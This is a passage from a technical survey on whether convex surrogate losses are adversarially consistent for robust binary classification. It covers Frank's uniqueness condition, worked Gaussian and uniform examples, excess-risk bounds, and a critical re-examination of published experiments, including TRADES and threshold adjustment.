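At ε = 0.1, η must therefore be above about 0.525 or below about 0.475. At an input with η = 0.51, the best logistic score is 0.04, and the adversary can reverse the sign of any score smaller than 0.1. Maximising the logistic loss over the ball lowers the bound on η only from 0.525 to 0.524.

This result concerns calibration, which does not imply consistency for linear models, as the previous section showed. Bao and colleagues point out that convex losses are consistent under the conditions of a theorem by Awasthi and colleagues. One of these conditions is that some linear model has zero adversarial risk, which rules out label noise.

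Even with low noise, convex losses can be inconsistent when the score function may be any measurable function. They fail on the earlier two-point example, which has no label noise, because the attack creates the tie.

### Unique up to degeneracy

The condition that does settle the matter concerns the adversarial Bayes classifier. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, describes a classifier by the set A of points that it labels +1, and defines uniqueness as follows:

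An adversarial Bayes classifier is a set with the lowest possible adversarial risk. Two such sets A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable set E with A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ E ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ attains this lowest risk too. When all sets with the lowest risk are equivalent to one another, the adversarial Bayes classifier counts as unique up to degeneracy.

So wherever two optimal classifiers disagree, one can assign any labels without raising the adversarial risk. In ordinary classification, it is enough for two classifiers to agree except on a set of probability zero. This condition is too weak under attack because the adversary can move many inputs onto a single point, as in the earlier counterexample with the origin.

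An example from the same paper shows a harmless disagreement. The label −1 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and the label +1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. For ε = 1/8, predicting +1 everywhere is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 0.1. Changing the prediction to −1 on any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 doesn't change this risk, because no input with label +1 lies within 1/8 of that interval, and the adversary can still move almost every input with label −1 to a point where the prediction is +1.

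Frank's theorem connects this notion to consistency:

Suppose the data have a density and φ is a classically consistent convex loss that is non-increasing and tends to zero at large margins. Then φ is adversarially consistent for this distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The condition depends on the distribution and ε but not on the loss. So for any distribution with a density, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses either all work or all fail. The theorem also holds for classically consistent non-convex losses with C*(½) = φ(0), such as the sigmoid.

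For data with a density and ε > 0, Frank gives two equivalent tests for uniqueness:

- every adversarial Bayes classifier makes the same share of its errors on the label −1;
- some optimal attack leaves η* = ½ with probability zero, where η* is the probability of the label +1 after the attack.

The two uniform classes above fail both tests when ε = 0.3. Every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 has the optimal adversarial risk of 0.1, but the errors all fall on inputs with label −1 when the threshold is −0.1 and on inputs with label +1 when it is 0.1. An optimal attack moves each class 0.3 towards the other, so that they overlap from −0.1 to 0.1 with equal densities, and the 20% of the data in that overlap is equally likely to have either label.

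Because of these ties, a sequence can minimise the adversarial surrogate risk without minimising the adversarial risk. Let fₙ be n above 0.1 and −n below −0.1, and in between give it the wrong signs, with 1/n to the left of 0 and −1/n to the right. The adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum, 0.2 φ(0). Without an adversary fₙ makes no errors, but an adversary can cause an error on every input between −0.4 and −0.2 or between 0.2 and 0.4, so the adversarial risk is 0.2, twice the optimum.

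If the gap between the classes shrinks to zero, convex losses fail on the same construction for every ε from just above 0 to ½, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and the labels have no noise. Frank also points to a distribution where the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique but the adversarial one is not unique at any radius.

### Why ties after the attack decide the matter

To prove that uniqueness is sufficient, Frank uses the same fixed optimal attack as in the consistency proof for losses with C*(½) < φ(0). That proof relies on a band of scores around zero whose conditional risk is clearly above the minimum for every η. Convex losses have no band that works for every η, but for each r > 0 they have one that works wherever η* is at least r from ½.

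If the attack leaves no ties, we can choose r to make the fraction of attacked data with η* within r of ½ as small as we like. Along a minimising sequence, nearly all the other attacked points eventually have scores with the correct sign and outside the band. By the earlier argument, the fixed attack then misses only a vanishing share of the possible errors among these points. The adversarial risk therefore converges to its optimum.

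This half of the theorem also holds for distributions without a density. It covers every distribution with zero adversarial risk, because no attack can then move inputs with different labels to the same point. It also covers the earlier two-point example with a 60:40 split, where moving both inputs to 0 gives η* = 0.4.

For the other half, Frank compares two adversarial Bayes classifiers that differ only at tied points, which one labels −1 and the other +1. If the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique, the density assumption guarantees that some set Ã between these two is not optimal. The earlier ±1/n construction then assigns 1/n to tied points inside Ã and −1/n to tied points outside it. Elsewhere the scores stay optimal, or large and finite where the optimal score is infinite. The adversarial risk of these scores stays at that of Ã, so consistency fails.

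### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the labels −1 and +1 are equally frequent, and each class is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to its label. Convex losses are adversarially consistent for this distribution if and only if ε < 1.

At ε = 2, the adversary can shift both classes to the same centre, 0, so that every point is equally likely to come from either class. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore ½, and both constant classifiers attain it. These two classifiers are not equivalent up to degeneracy, because the classifier that predicts +1 above 0 lies between them and has a much higher risk. The adversary can make it misclassify every +1 input up to 2 and every −1 input above −2, which is 84.1% of each class.

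The functions fₙ(x) = sign(x)/n make the same predictions as this classifier and form a minimising sequence. Their scores are within 1/n of zero, so their adversarial surrogate risk tends to the minimum, φ(0), for every convex loss φ. For the hinge loss and n = 100, the surrogate risk is 1.007 and the minimum is 1. The adversarial risk is 0.841 for every n. These functions also agree with the ordinary Bayes classifier, so their error rate without an adversary is 15.9%, the lowest possible.

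At ε = 0.5, the threshold at 0 has an adversarial risk of 0.309. To confirm that it is the only optimal classifier up to degeneracy, we can use a procedure from Frank for one-dimensional data with a density. Every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one that divides the line into intervals longer than 2ε with alternating labels. Let p₋ and p₊ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by its frequency. If they are smooth, a boundary a where the prediction changes from −1 to +1 must satisfy

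p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε) and p₊′(a + ε) ≥ p₋′(a − ε).

These are the usual conditions for a minimum. Moving the boundary slightly to the right adds errors on +1 inputs near a + ε and removes errors on −1 inputs near a − ε. For a boundary where the prediction changes from +1 to −1, p₊ and p₋ are swapped in the conditions.

With ε = 0.5, the equation for a change from −1 to +1 has the single solution a = 0, which satisfies the inequality. The equation for a change from +1 to −1 has the same single solution, but there the inequality fails. The remaining candidates are the threshold at 0, with a risk of 0.309, and the two constant classifiers, each with a risk of 0.5. The threshold has the lowest risk, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. With ε = 2, the inequality fails for both kinds of boundary, so the two constant classifiers are the only candidates.

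| ε | Adversarial risk of the threshold at 0 | Lowest adversarial risk | Unique up to degeneracy | Convex losses consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.460 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.500 | no | no |

(The last column refers to the losses that the theorem covers.)

The original data violate Massart's condition for every ξ, because η passes continuously through ½ at x = 0. Convex losses are still consistent at ε = 0.5. Low label noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for consistency over all measurable functions.

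The failure for ε ≥ 1 occurs only when the classes are equally frequent. If 60% of the data are labeled −1, an attack that merges the classes leaves η* = 0.4 everywhere, and convex losses are consistent at every radius. Frank observes more generally that when the classes differ in frequency, uniqueness often fails for only a few values of ε.

Convex losses can also work when the two classes are equally frequent. For two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different variances, Frank reports uniqueness at every ε. Far enough from the mean, the wider class has a higher density than the narrower one even after the adversary moves both. A classifier that predicts the wider class only in the far tails therefore beats both constant classifiers, however large ε is.

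In higher dimensions, no general procedure exists for finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers up to degeneracy.

### How fast the adversarial risk falls

Consistency on a distribution says nothing about how small the surrogate risk must be. In a later paper, Frank bounds the excess adversarial risk in terms of the excess surrogate risk for losses that are non-increasing and tend to zero. The simplest bound applies when some optimal attack leaves η* at least m away from ½ everywhere, which is Massart's condition for the attacked data:

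R_ε(f) − inf R_ε ≤ K · ( R_φ,ε(f) − inf R_φ,ε ), where K = 2.62 / ( φ(0) − C*(½ − m) ).

This has the same form as the bound for losses with C*(½) < φ(0), but C* now stands at ½ − m instead of ½, so K is finite for convex losses as well. The Gaussian example with ε = 2 and unequal classes satisfies the condition, since merging the classes leaves the same η* everywhere:

| Class frequencies | m | K, hinge loss | K, logistic loss |
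|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.1 | 13 | 130 |
| 50.1% and 49.9% | 0.001 | 1,300 | 1.3 million |

The large constants in the last row reflect a real difficulty, since functions with nearly minimal hinge risk can still have high adversarial risk. For the 50.1:49.9 split, the functions sign(x)/n still have an adversarial risk of 0.841, while the optimum is 0.499. Their hinge risk tends to 1, and the minimum is 0.998. They are therefore no longer a minimising sequence, but training would have to get within 0.002 of the minimum hinge risk to rule them out.

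The original data can satisfy Massart's condition even when the attacked data does not, as the two uniform classes show. It is an open question which assumptions on the original data, other than zero adversarial risk, would guarantee the condition for the attacked data.

When η* comes arbitrarily close to ½ without any ties, as with the equally frequent Gaussian classes at ε = 0.5, a weaker bound applies. Let H(z) be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the share of attacked data with η* within z of ½. With ψ as in the classical bound and s = ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate risk / 6), Frank proves

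R_ε(f) − inf R_ε ≤ 6 · ( s + √( 2e · H(s) · ln(1/(2H(s))) ) ),

provided that H(s) is below about 0.18. (For larger values the argument gives only a bound above 1.) The more of the attacked data lies near a tie, the larger H is and the weaker the bound.

In the Gaussian example, the optimal attack moves the class centres to −0.5 and 0.5, and a direct calculation gives H(z) ≤ 2.82z. Frank's general estimate for Gaussian classes gives a weaker bound of 16z. The published example assumes that the original means are at most √2 standard deviations apart. The means here are farther apart, but the calculation only needs the attacked classes to be close. For the hinge loss, an excess surrogate risk of one in a million guarantees an excess adversarial risk of at most 0.036. When the excess surrogate risk is above about 0.0017, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

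The factor of 6 comes from the method of proof, and it is unknown whether the bound is the best possible. But no linear bound can hold for this distribution, even with the hinge loss. One counterexample is a score function that is −1 up to −t and 1 from t onwards, with tiny scores of the wrong sign in between (positive to the left of 0 and negative to the right). For t = 0.1, its hinge risk is about 0.0018 above the minimum and its adversarial risk is 0.036 above. For t = 0.01, these excesses are about 0.00002 and 0.0035. Dividing t by ten divides the excess adversarial risk by ten but the excess hinge risk by a hundred, so the excess adversarial risk can shrink as slowly as the square root of the excess hinge risk. Without an adversary, the excess error rate never exceeds the excess hinge risk.

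All of these bounds allow any measurable score function. For restricted families, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* extends its negative result for convex losses to the sigmoid, but proves useful bounds for the ρ-margin loss, maximised over the ball, with linear models and one-hidden-layer neural networks. It is an open question whether Frank's bounds can improve the known guarantees for restricted families.

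## What do experiments show, and what follows for adversarial training?

Published experiments that compare convex with non-convex losses under adversarial attack are small, and most train linear classifiers on two-dimensional data. Some of the failures in these experiments have causes other than convexity. Adversarial training of deep networks still relies on convex losses, and no published experiment appears to test whether the theoretical failure occurs in those networks.

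### Linear classifiers on Gaussian data

For their corrigendum, Bao and colleagues reran their simulations with shifted versions of the ramp, sigmoid, hinge and logistic losses. They used two data sets:

- "twonorm" has two equally frequent Gaussian classes, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate;
- "advnorm" has the same centres and a standard deviation of 0.142, but every +1 input whose coordinates add up to between 0 and 0.25 has its label flipped to −1.

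Bao and colleagues trained a linear model with a constant term on 500 points, using 3,000 steps of gradient descent and rescaling the parameters to norm 1 after every step. On 500 test points, the ramp and sigmoid losses approached the lowest adversarial risk for both data sets. The hinge loss did so only on twonorm, and the logistic loss did so on neither. They read the logistic result as agreeing with their theorem that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models.

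Inconsistency cannot be the reason on twonorm, though. For any weight vector w of length 1, the margin y w·x is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. Its mean is largest when w points from the centre of the −1 class to the centre of the +1 class, so this direction minimises both the expected value of any decreasing loss and the adversarial risk. Adding a constant term raises the margin for one class by as much as it lowers it for the other, so by convexity it only raises the logistic risk. The logistic risk has no other minimum here. A run that ends far from the optimal classifier has therefore not minimised the loss, because of a fault in the optimisation or the code.

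The contrast between hinge and ramp on advnorm is also odd. Bao and colleagues list the lowest hinge risks as 0.778 and 1.100 on the two data sets, exactly twice the ramp's 0.389 and 0.550. These numbers fit a shift of 0.2, for which the hinge loss is 1.2 − α and the ramp loss is half that at every margin α between −0.8 and 1.2. Practically all margins on these data fall in that range for any sensible classifier, so the two losses favour the same classifier.

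The optimal adversarial risk, which serves as the baseline, is still uncertain. Awasthi and colleagues pointed out an error in the original value, and the corrigendum gives 0.012 for twonorm and 0.067 for advnorm. However, the printed parameters give about 0.0006 and 0.026 for the classifier listed there as optimal. An error in the baseline shifts the excess risk of all four losses equally, so it does not change their ranking, but it does weaken the claim that the excess risk of the ramp and sigmoid losses tends to zero.

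### Handwritten digits

Bao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They took two digits at a time, reduced each image to its first two principal components, and ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent with every loss shifted by 0.5. The table gives the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1, averaged over 50 trials:

| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
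|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.321 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.281 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.307 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.233 | 0.340 | 0.233 | 0.269 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.287 |
| 0 and 7 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.302 |
| 0 and 8 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.263 |
| 0 and 9 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.279 |

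Bao and colleagues conclude that non-convex losses, especially the ramp loss, outperform convex ones. The table supports this when the ramp loss is compared with the logistic loss. But the convex hinge loss beats the sigmoid loss on seven of the nine pairs. It also beats the ramp loss on two pairs and ties with it on a third.

The logistic loss does badly even without an adversary. On the 0-against-1 task, its ordinary error rate is 0.228, compared with 0.038 for the hinge loss and 0.005 for the sigmoid loss. These errors make up about 70% of its adversarial risk of 0.321, and a theory of robustness does not explain them.

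The cause of the large logistic errors remains unclear. The constraint on the weights may contribute, if it applied to these runs as well. Ordinary logistic regression can enlarge the weights until correctly classified inputs have high scores and hardly affect the loss. With parameters of norm 1 and inputs in the unit ball, scores stay small. The shifted logistic loss then has a slope of −0.38 at a margin of 1, compared with −0.82 at a margin of −1, so raising the scores of inputs that are already safe still lowers the loss. This is a handicap, but it should affect the shifted hinge loss more, because that loss has a slope of −1 over the whole range. Slow training is not an obvious explanation either, because the logistic loss is steeper than the sigmoid at every margin.

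### Two tests where non-convex losses fail as well

Awasthi and colleagues designed two distributions on which minimizing a calibrated loss selects the wrong linear classifier. They again used weight vectors of length 1, w = (cos t, sin t), with no constant term. They shifted the four losses by 0.2 and searched over a grid of angles t instead of using gradient descent.

In the first test, inputs are uniform on the unit circle and ε is √2/2, about 0.707. The labels are +1 in the first and fourth quadrants and −1 in the third. In the second quadrant they are −1 with probability ¾ and +1 otherwise. For a weight vector w, the adversary can cause an error on every input at least 45° from both w and −w. These inputs make up half of the circle, so no weight vector has an adversarial risk below ½. The weight vector at 45° attains this minimum because it classifies the first and third quadrants correctly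 and the adversary can cause errors only in the other two.

The hinge loss equals 1.2 minus the margin here, so minimising it maximises the average margin, and the points in those quadrants still count. The average of y x points in the direction (7, 1), at an angle of 0.142 radians, or about 8°. The classifier's positive region now extends into the noisy second quadrant, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, and its adversarial risk is 0.526.

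In the second test, ε is 0.1 and each class lies on a vertical line segment. The +1 inputs are (0.109, z) with z uniform between 0 and 0.994, and the −1 inputs are their reflections through the origin. The weight vector (1, 0) gives every input a margin of 0.109, slightly more than ε, so its adversarial risk is 0. But a nearly vertical weight vector has a larger average margin, because it raises the margins of inputs with large z while lowering those of inputs with z near 0.

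| Loss | Angle, circle | Adversarial risk, circle | Angle, segments | Adversarial risk, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.142 | 0.526 | 1.355 | 0.070 |
| Logistic | 0.141 | 0.526 | 1.334 | 0.076 |
| Ramp | 0.129 | 0.526 | 1.355 | 0.078 |
| Sigmoid | 0.132 | 0.526 | 1.350 | 0.078 |
| Best possible | 0.785 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

(The hinge value of 0.070 is probably a misprint for 0.078, since the hinge and ramp losses choose the same angle. The sigmoid's risk on the circle follows from its angle.)

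Awasthi and colleagues count both the ramp and the sigmoid as calibrated. The ramp with this shift is calibrated only under the definition that Bao and colleagues later withdrew, but the sigmoid also meets the corrected definition. The sigmoid's failure is another case of a calibrated loss that is inconsistent for linear models, because they must use the same weight vector for every input.

Awasthi and colleagues also tried two losses that reach zero at a small margin. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 has zero risk only for the weight vector (1, 0), so minimizing it finds the optimum. The convex loss max(0.05 − α, 0) has zero risk both there and at an angle of 30°, where the adversarial risk is 0.011. Convexity does not cause this failure, because the loss max(0.109 − α, 0) is also convex and has zero risk only at (1, 0).

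The convex hinge and logistic losses fail on the segments because the weights are constrained, and both would succeed if the weights could grow. For a linear classifier with weights w of any length, the worst margin within the ball is y w·x − ε‖w‖. With w = (K, 0), this is 0.109K − 0.1K = 0.009K for every input. At K = 112 it exceeds 1, so the hinge loss, maximised over the ball, is zero everywhere. The logistic risk, maximised the same way, tends to zero as K grows. For both losses the adversarial risk is at most R_φ,ε(f)/φ(0), so it tends to zero along every minimising sequence.

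Theory provides better evidence for non-convex losses in linear models. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) studies linear classifiers adversarially trained on noisy labels, and proves stronger guarantees on their robust accuracy with a non-convex sigmoidal loss than with typical convex losses.

### The losses that adversarial training uses

Deep networks usually give each class its own score and convert the scores into probabilities. The standard loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes and scores z₊ and z₋, cross-entropy equals

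ln(1 + e^(−y(z₊ − z₋))),

which is the logistic loss of the score f = z₊ − z₋. Maximising it over the ε-ball gives exactly the kind of objective that the negative theorem covers.

This objective remains standard. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, describes existing adversarial training methods as different uses of two ingredients. One is cross-entropy, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares two training objectives: cross-entropy on attacked inputs and a method called TRADES, which minimises

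cross-entropy at x + β · KL(prediction at x ‖ prediction at x′),

where x′ is an attacked version of x. TRADES also serves as a baseline in *SORA* (2026), with β = 6 and a ten-step attack that maximises the KL term. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), researchers have extended adversarial training to vision-language models and to language models, where it defends against prompts designed to get around safety training. The consistency theorems do not cover those settings, which go beyond binary classification of points in a ball.

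TRADES also fails on the one-point counterexample, although its objective does not have the form φ(y f(x)) maximised over a ball. The score functions fₙ in that example take the values ±1/n. As n grows, the cross-entropy at x₀ tends to its minimum of ln 2, and the KL divergence between the two nearly equal predictions tends to its minimum of zero. For n = 100 and β = 6, the objective is only about 0.0003 above its minimum, but the adversarial risk is 1 instead of ½. Any weighted sum of cross-entropy and KL terms fails in the same way, because each term approaches its minimum.

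*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, proves a bound on the adversarial risk. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first bounds the excess ordinary error, using the classical theory of calibrated losses. The second is the probability that an input is correctly classified but close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. In the one-point example the second term stays at ½, so the bound is correct, but the KL term that replaces this probability during training tends to zero.

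*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that the divergence term makes TRADES uncalibrated. Its main objection is that replacing the error with a surrogate produces weak attacks, and it proposes a method in which the attacker and the classifier optimise separate objectives. Such attacks can arise with three or more classes. Suppose that at one point in the ball the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two others 0.30 each, while at a second point it gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point, so an attack that maximises it selects a point the network classifies correctly and misses the error at the second. With two classes, the highest logistic loss always occurs at the lowest margin, so an exact attack on the loss finds an error whenever one exists.

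### Does inconsistency explain low robust accuracy?

Awasthi and colleagues write that the lack of a principled loss may explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean inputs. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* likewise calls the choice of surrogate loss a key factor in designing robust algorithms.

Accuracy under attack is still far below accuracy on clean images, though the gap has narrowed. An early adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 98 robust models against changes of the same size. Their average accuracy is 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.3%.

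The inconsistency of convex losses cannot by itself explain these numbers, because it does not imply that gradient descent on a network follows one of the sequences that fail. By the results of the previous section, no such sequence exists if a perfectly robust classifier is possible, or if a worst-case attack leaves no ties. If *PRBench* is right that the existing methods still combine cross-entropy and KL terms, the rise from 46% to 75% is also evidence against the loss being the main obstacle.

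Overfitting is another cause. Li and Telgarsky plot a training run in which the adversarial error on the training set keeps falling while the error on test data rises after an early phase. A consistent loss would not prevent this, because consistency does not concern finite samples. Part of the error may also be unavoidable for any classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) derives lower bounds on the adversarial risk, including for cross-entropy, which help separate this part from the error that better training could remove.

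*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, for well-separated data of relatively high quality, infinitely many deep networks have arbitrarily small adversarial training error under the hinge or logistic loss and also generalise robustly. This too is an existence result, and it leaves open whether training finds one of those networks, so it does not show that convex losses are safe in deep networks.

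### Moving the decision threshold

Li and Telgarsky argue that convex losses are acceptable if one chooses the decision threshold well. Instead of predicting +1 wherever f is positive, the classifier predicts +1 wherever f exceeds some number t. For the logistic loss, their theorem states that every score function f satisfies

inf over t of R_ε(f − t) − inf R_ε ≤ 1.23 · √( R_φ,ε(f) − inf R_φ,ε ).

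If the adversarial logistic risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, some threshold therefore has an adversarial risk within about 0.12 of the optimum. This holds in the same setting as their result on exact minimisers. Similar bounds hold for other convex losses with a continuous derivative, but they do not cover the hinge loss, which has a kink.

The proof uses their formula for the surrogate risk as an integral of weighted adversarial errors over all thresholds t. Suppose the adversarial risk exceeds the optimum by at least Δ at every threshold. Near t = 0, errors on the two labels have almost equal weights, so the weighted error also exceeds its minimum there. For the logistic loss, both the width of this range and the excess within it are at least proportional to Δ. The surrogate risk must then exceed its minimum by at least a constant multiple of Δ², which explains the square root.

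The threshold t is chosen after training and depends on f and the data distribution. No fixed value works for all score functions, so the theorem does not contradict the inconsistency of the logistic loss at threshold zero. One could choose t on held-out data by finding the lowest score in the ball around each +1 example and the highest score in the ball around each −1 example. These extremes do not depend on t, so one attack per example is enough to count the errors at every threshold.

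The earlier example of two Gaussian classes at ε = 2 shows how small the correction can be. The scores of fₙ(x) = sign(x)/n all lie between −1/n and 1/n, so subtracting a threshold t above 1/n makes the classifier always predict −1, and subtracting a t below −1/n makes it always predict +1. Both constant classifiers are adversarially optimal, so for n = 100 a threshold of 0.011 reduces the adversarial risk from 0.841 to 0.5. However, the error rate on clean data rises from 15.9% to 50%.

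Li and Telgarsky also prove that adversarial training can reach the minimum surrogate risk for networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. As the number of training points N grows, with the width growing as √N and the number of steps as N, the adversarial logistic risk converges to the lowest value that any measurable function can attain. Together with the threshold theorem, this implies that the adversarial risk is optimal in the limit. The result assumes that every training step uses the strongest possible attack, which no known efficient algorithm can find, and that training stops while the weights are still close to their initial values. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether similar results hold for three or more classes or for state-of-the-art networks.

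For a trained binary network, the threshold theorem suggests a way to test whether inconsistency is the problem. If inconsistency is the problem, the surrogate risk is close to its minimum and some other threshold must give a much lower adversarial risk. If the adversarial risk stays at least 0.1 above the optimum at every threshold, the logistic risk must be at least 0.0066 above its minimum. In that case, the network has not fully minimised its loss on the true distribution, and the cause may be the optimisation, the model's size or the amount of data. The test is difficult to apply because the optimum is usually unknown.

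### Non-convex losses on networks

No one appears to have published a direct comparison, which would train the same deep binary classifier with the logistic loss and with an adversarially consistent loss, such as the shifted sigmoid, and attack both in the same way. The standard benchmarks have ten or more classes, while the consistency results for the shifted sigmoid and ρ-margin losses cover only binary classification.

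Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) report the nearest experiment in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to minimise the error count directly and compared them with networks trained on the logistic loss. On two CIFAR-10 classes, perturbations of size 0.0625 reduced accuracy by 27% for the error-count network and 83% for the logistic-loss network. On two ImageNet classes, the reductions were 20% and 45%. On MNIST, the two methods were about equally robust.

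These differences are large, but they do not test adversarial consistency, because both networks were trained on clean inputs and neither method minimised a loss over the ε-ball. Xue and colleagues added adversarial training only to a linear version of their method. The error count also gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so the attacks on the two networks may not have been equally strong.
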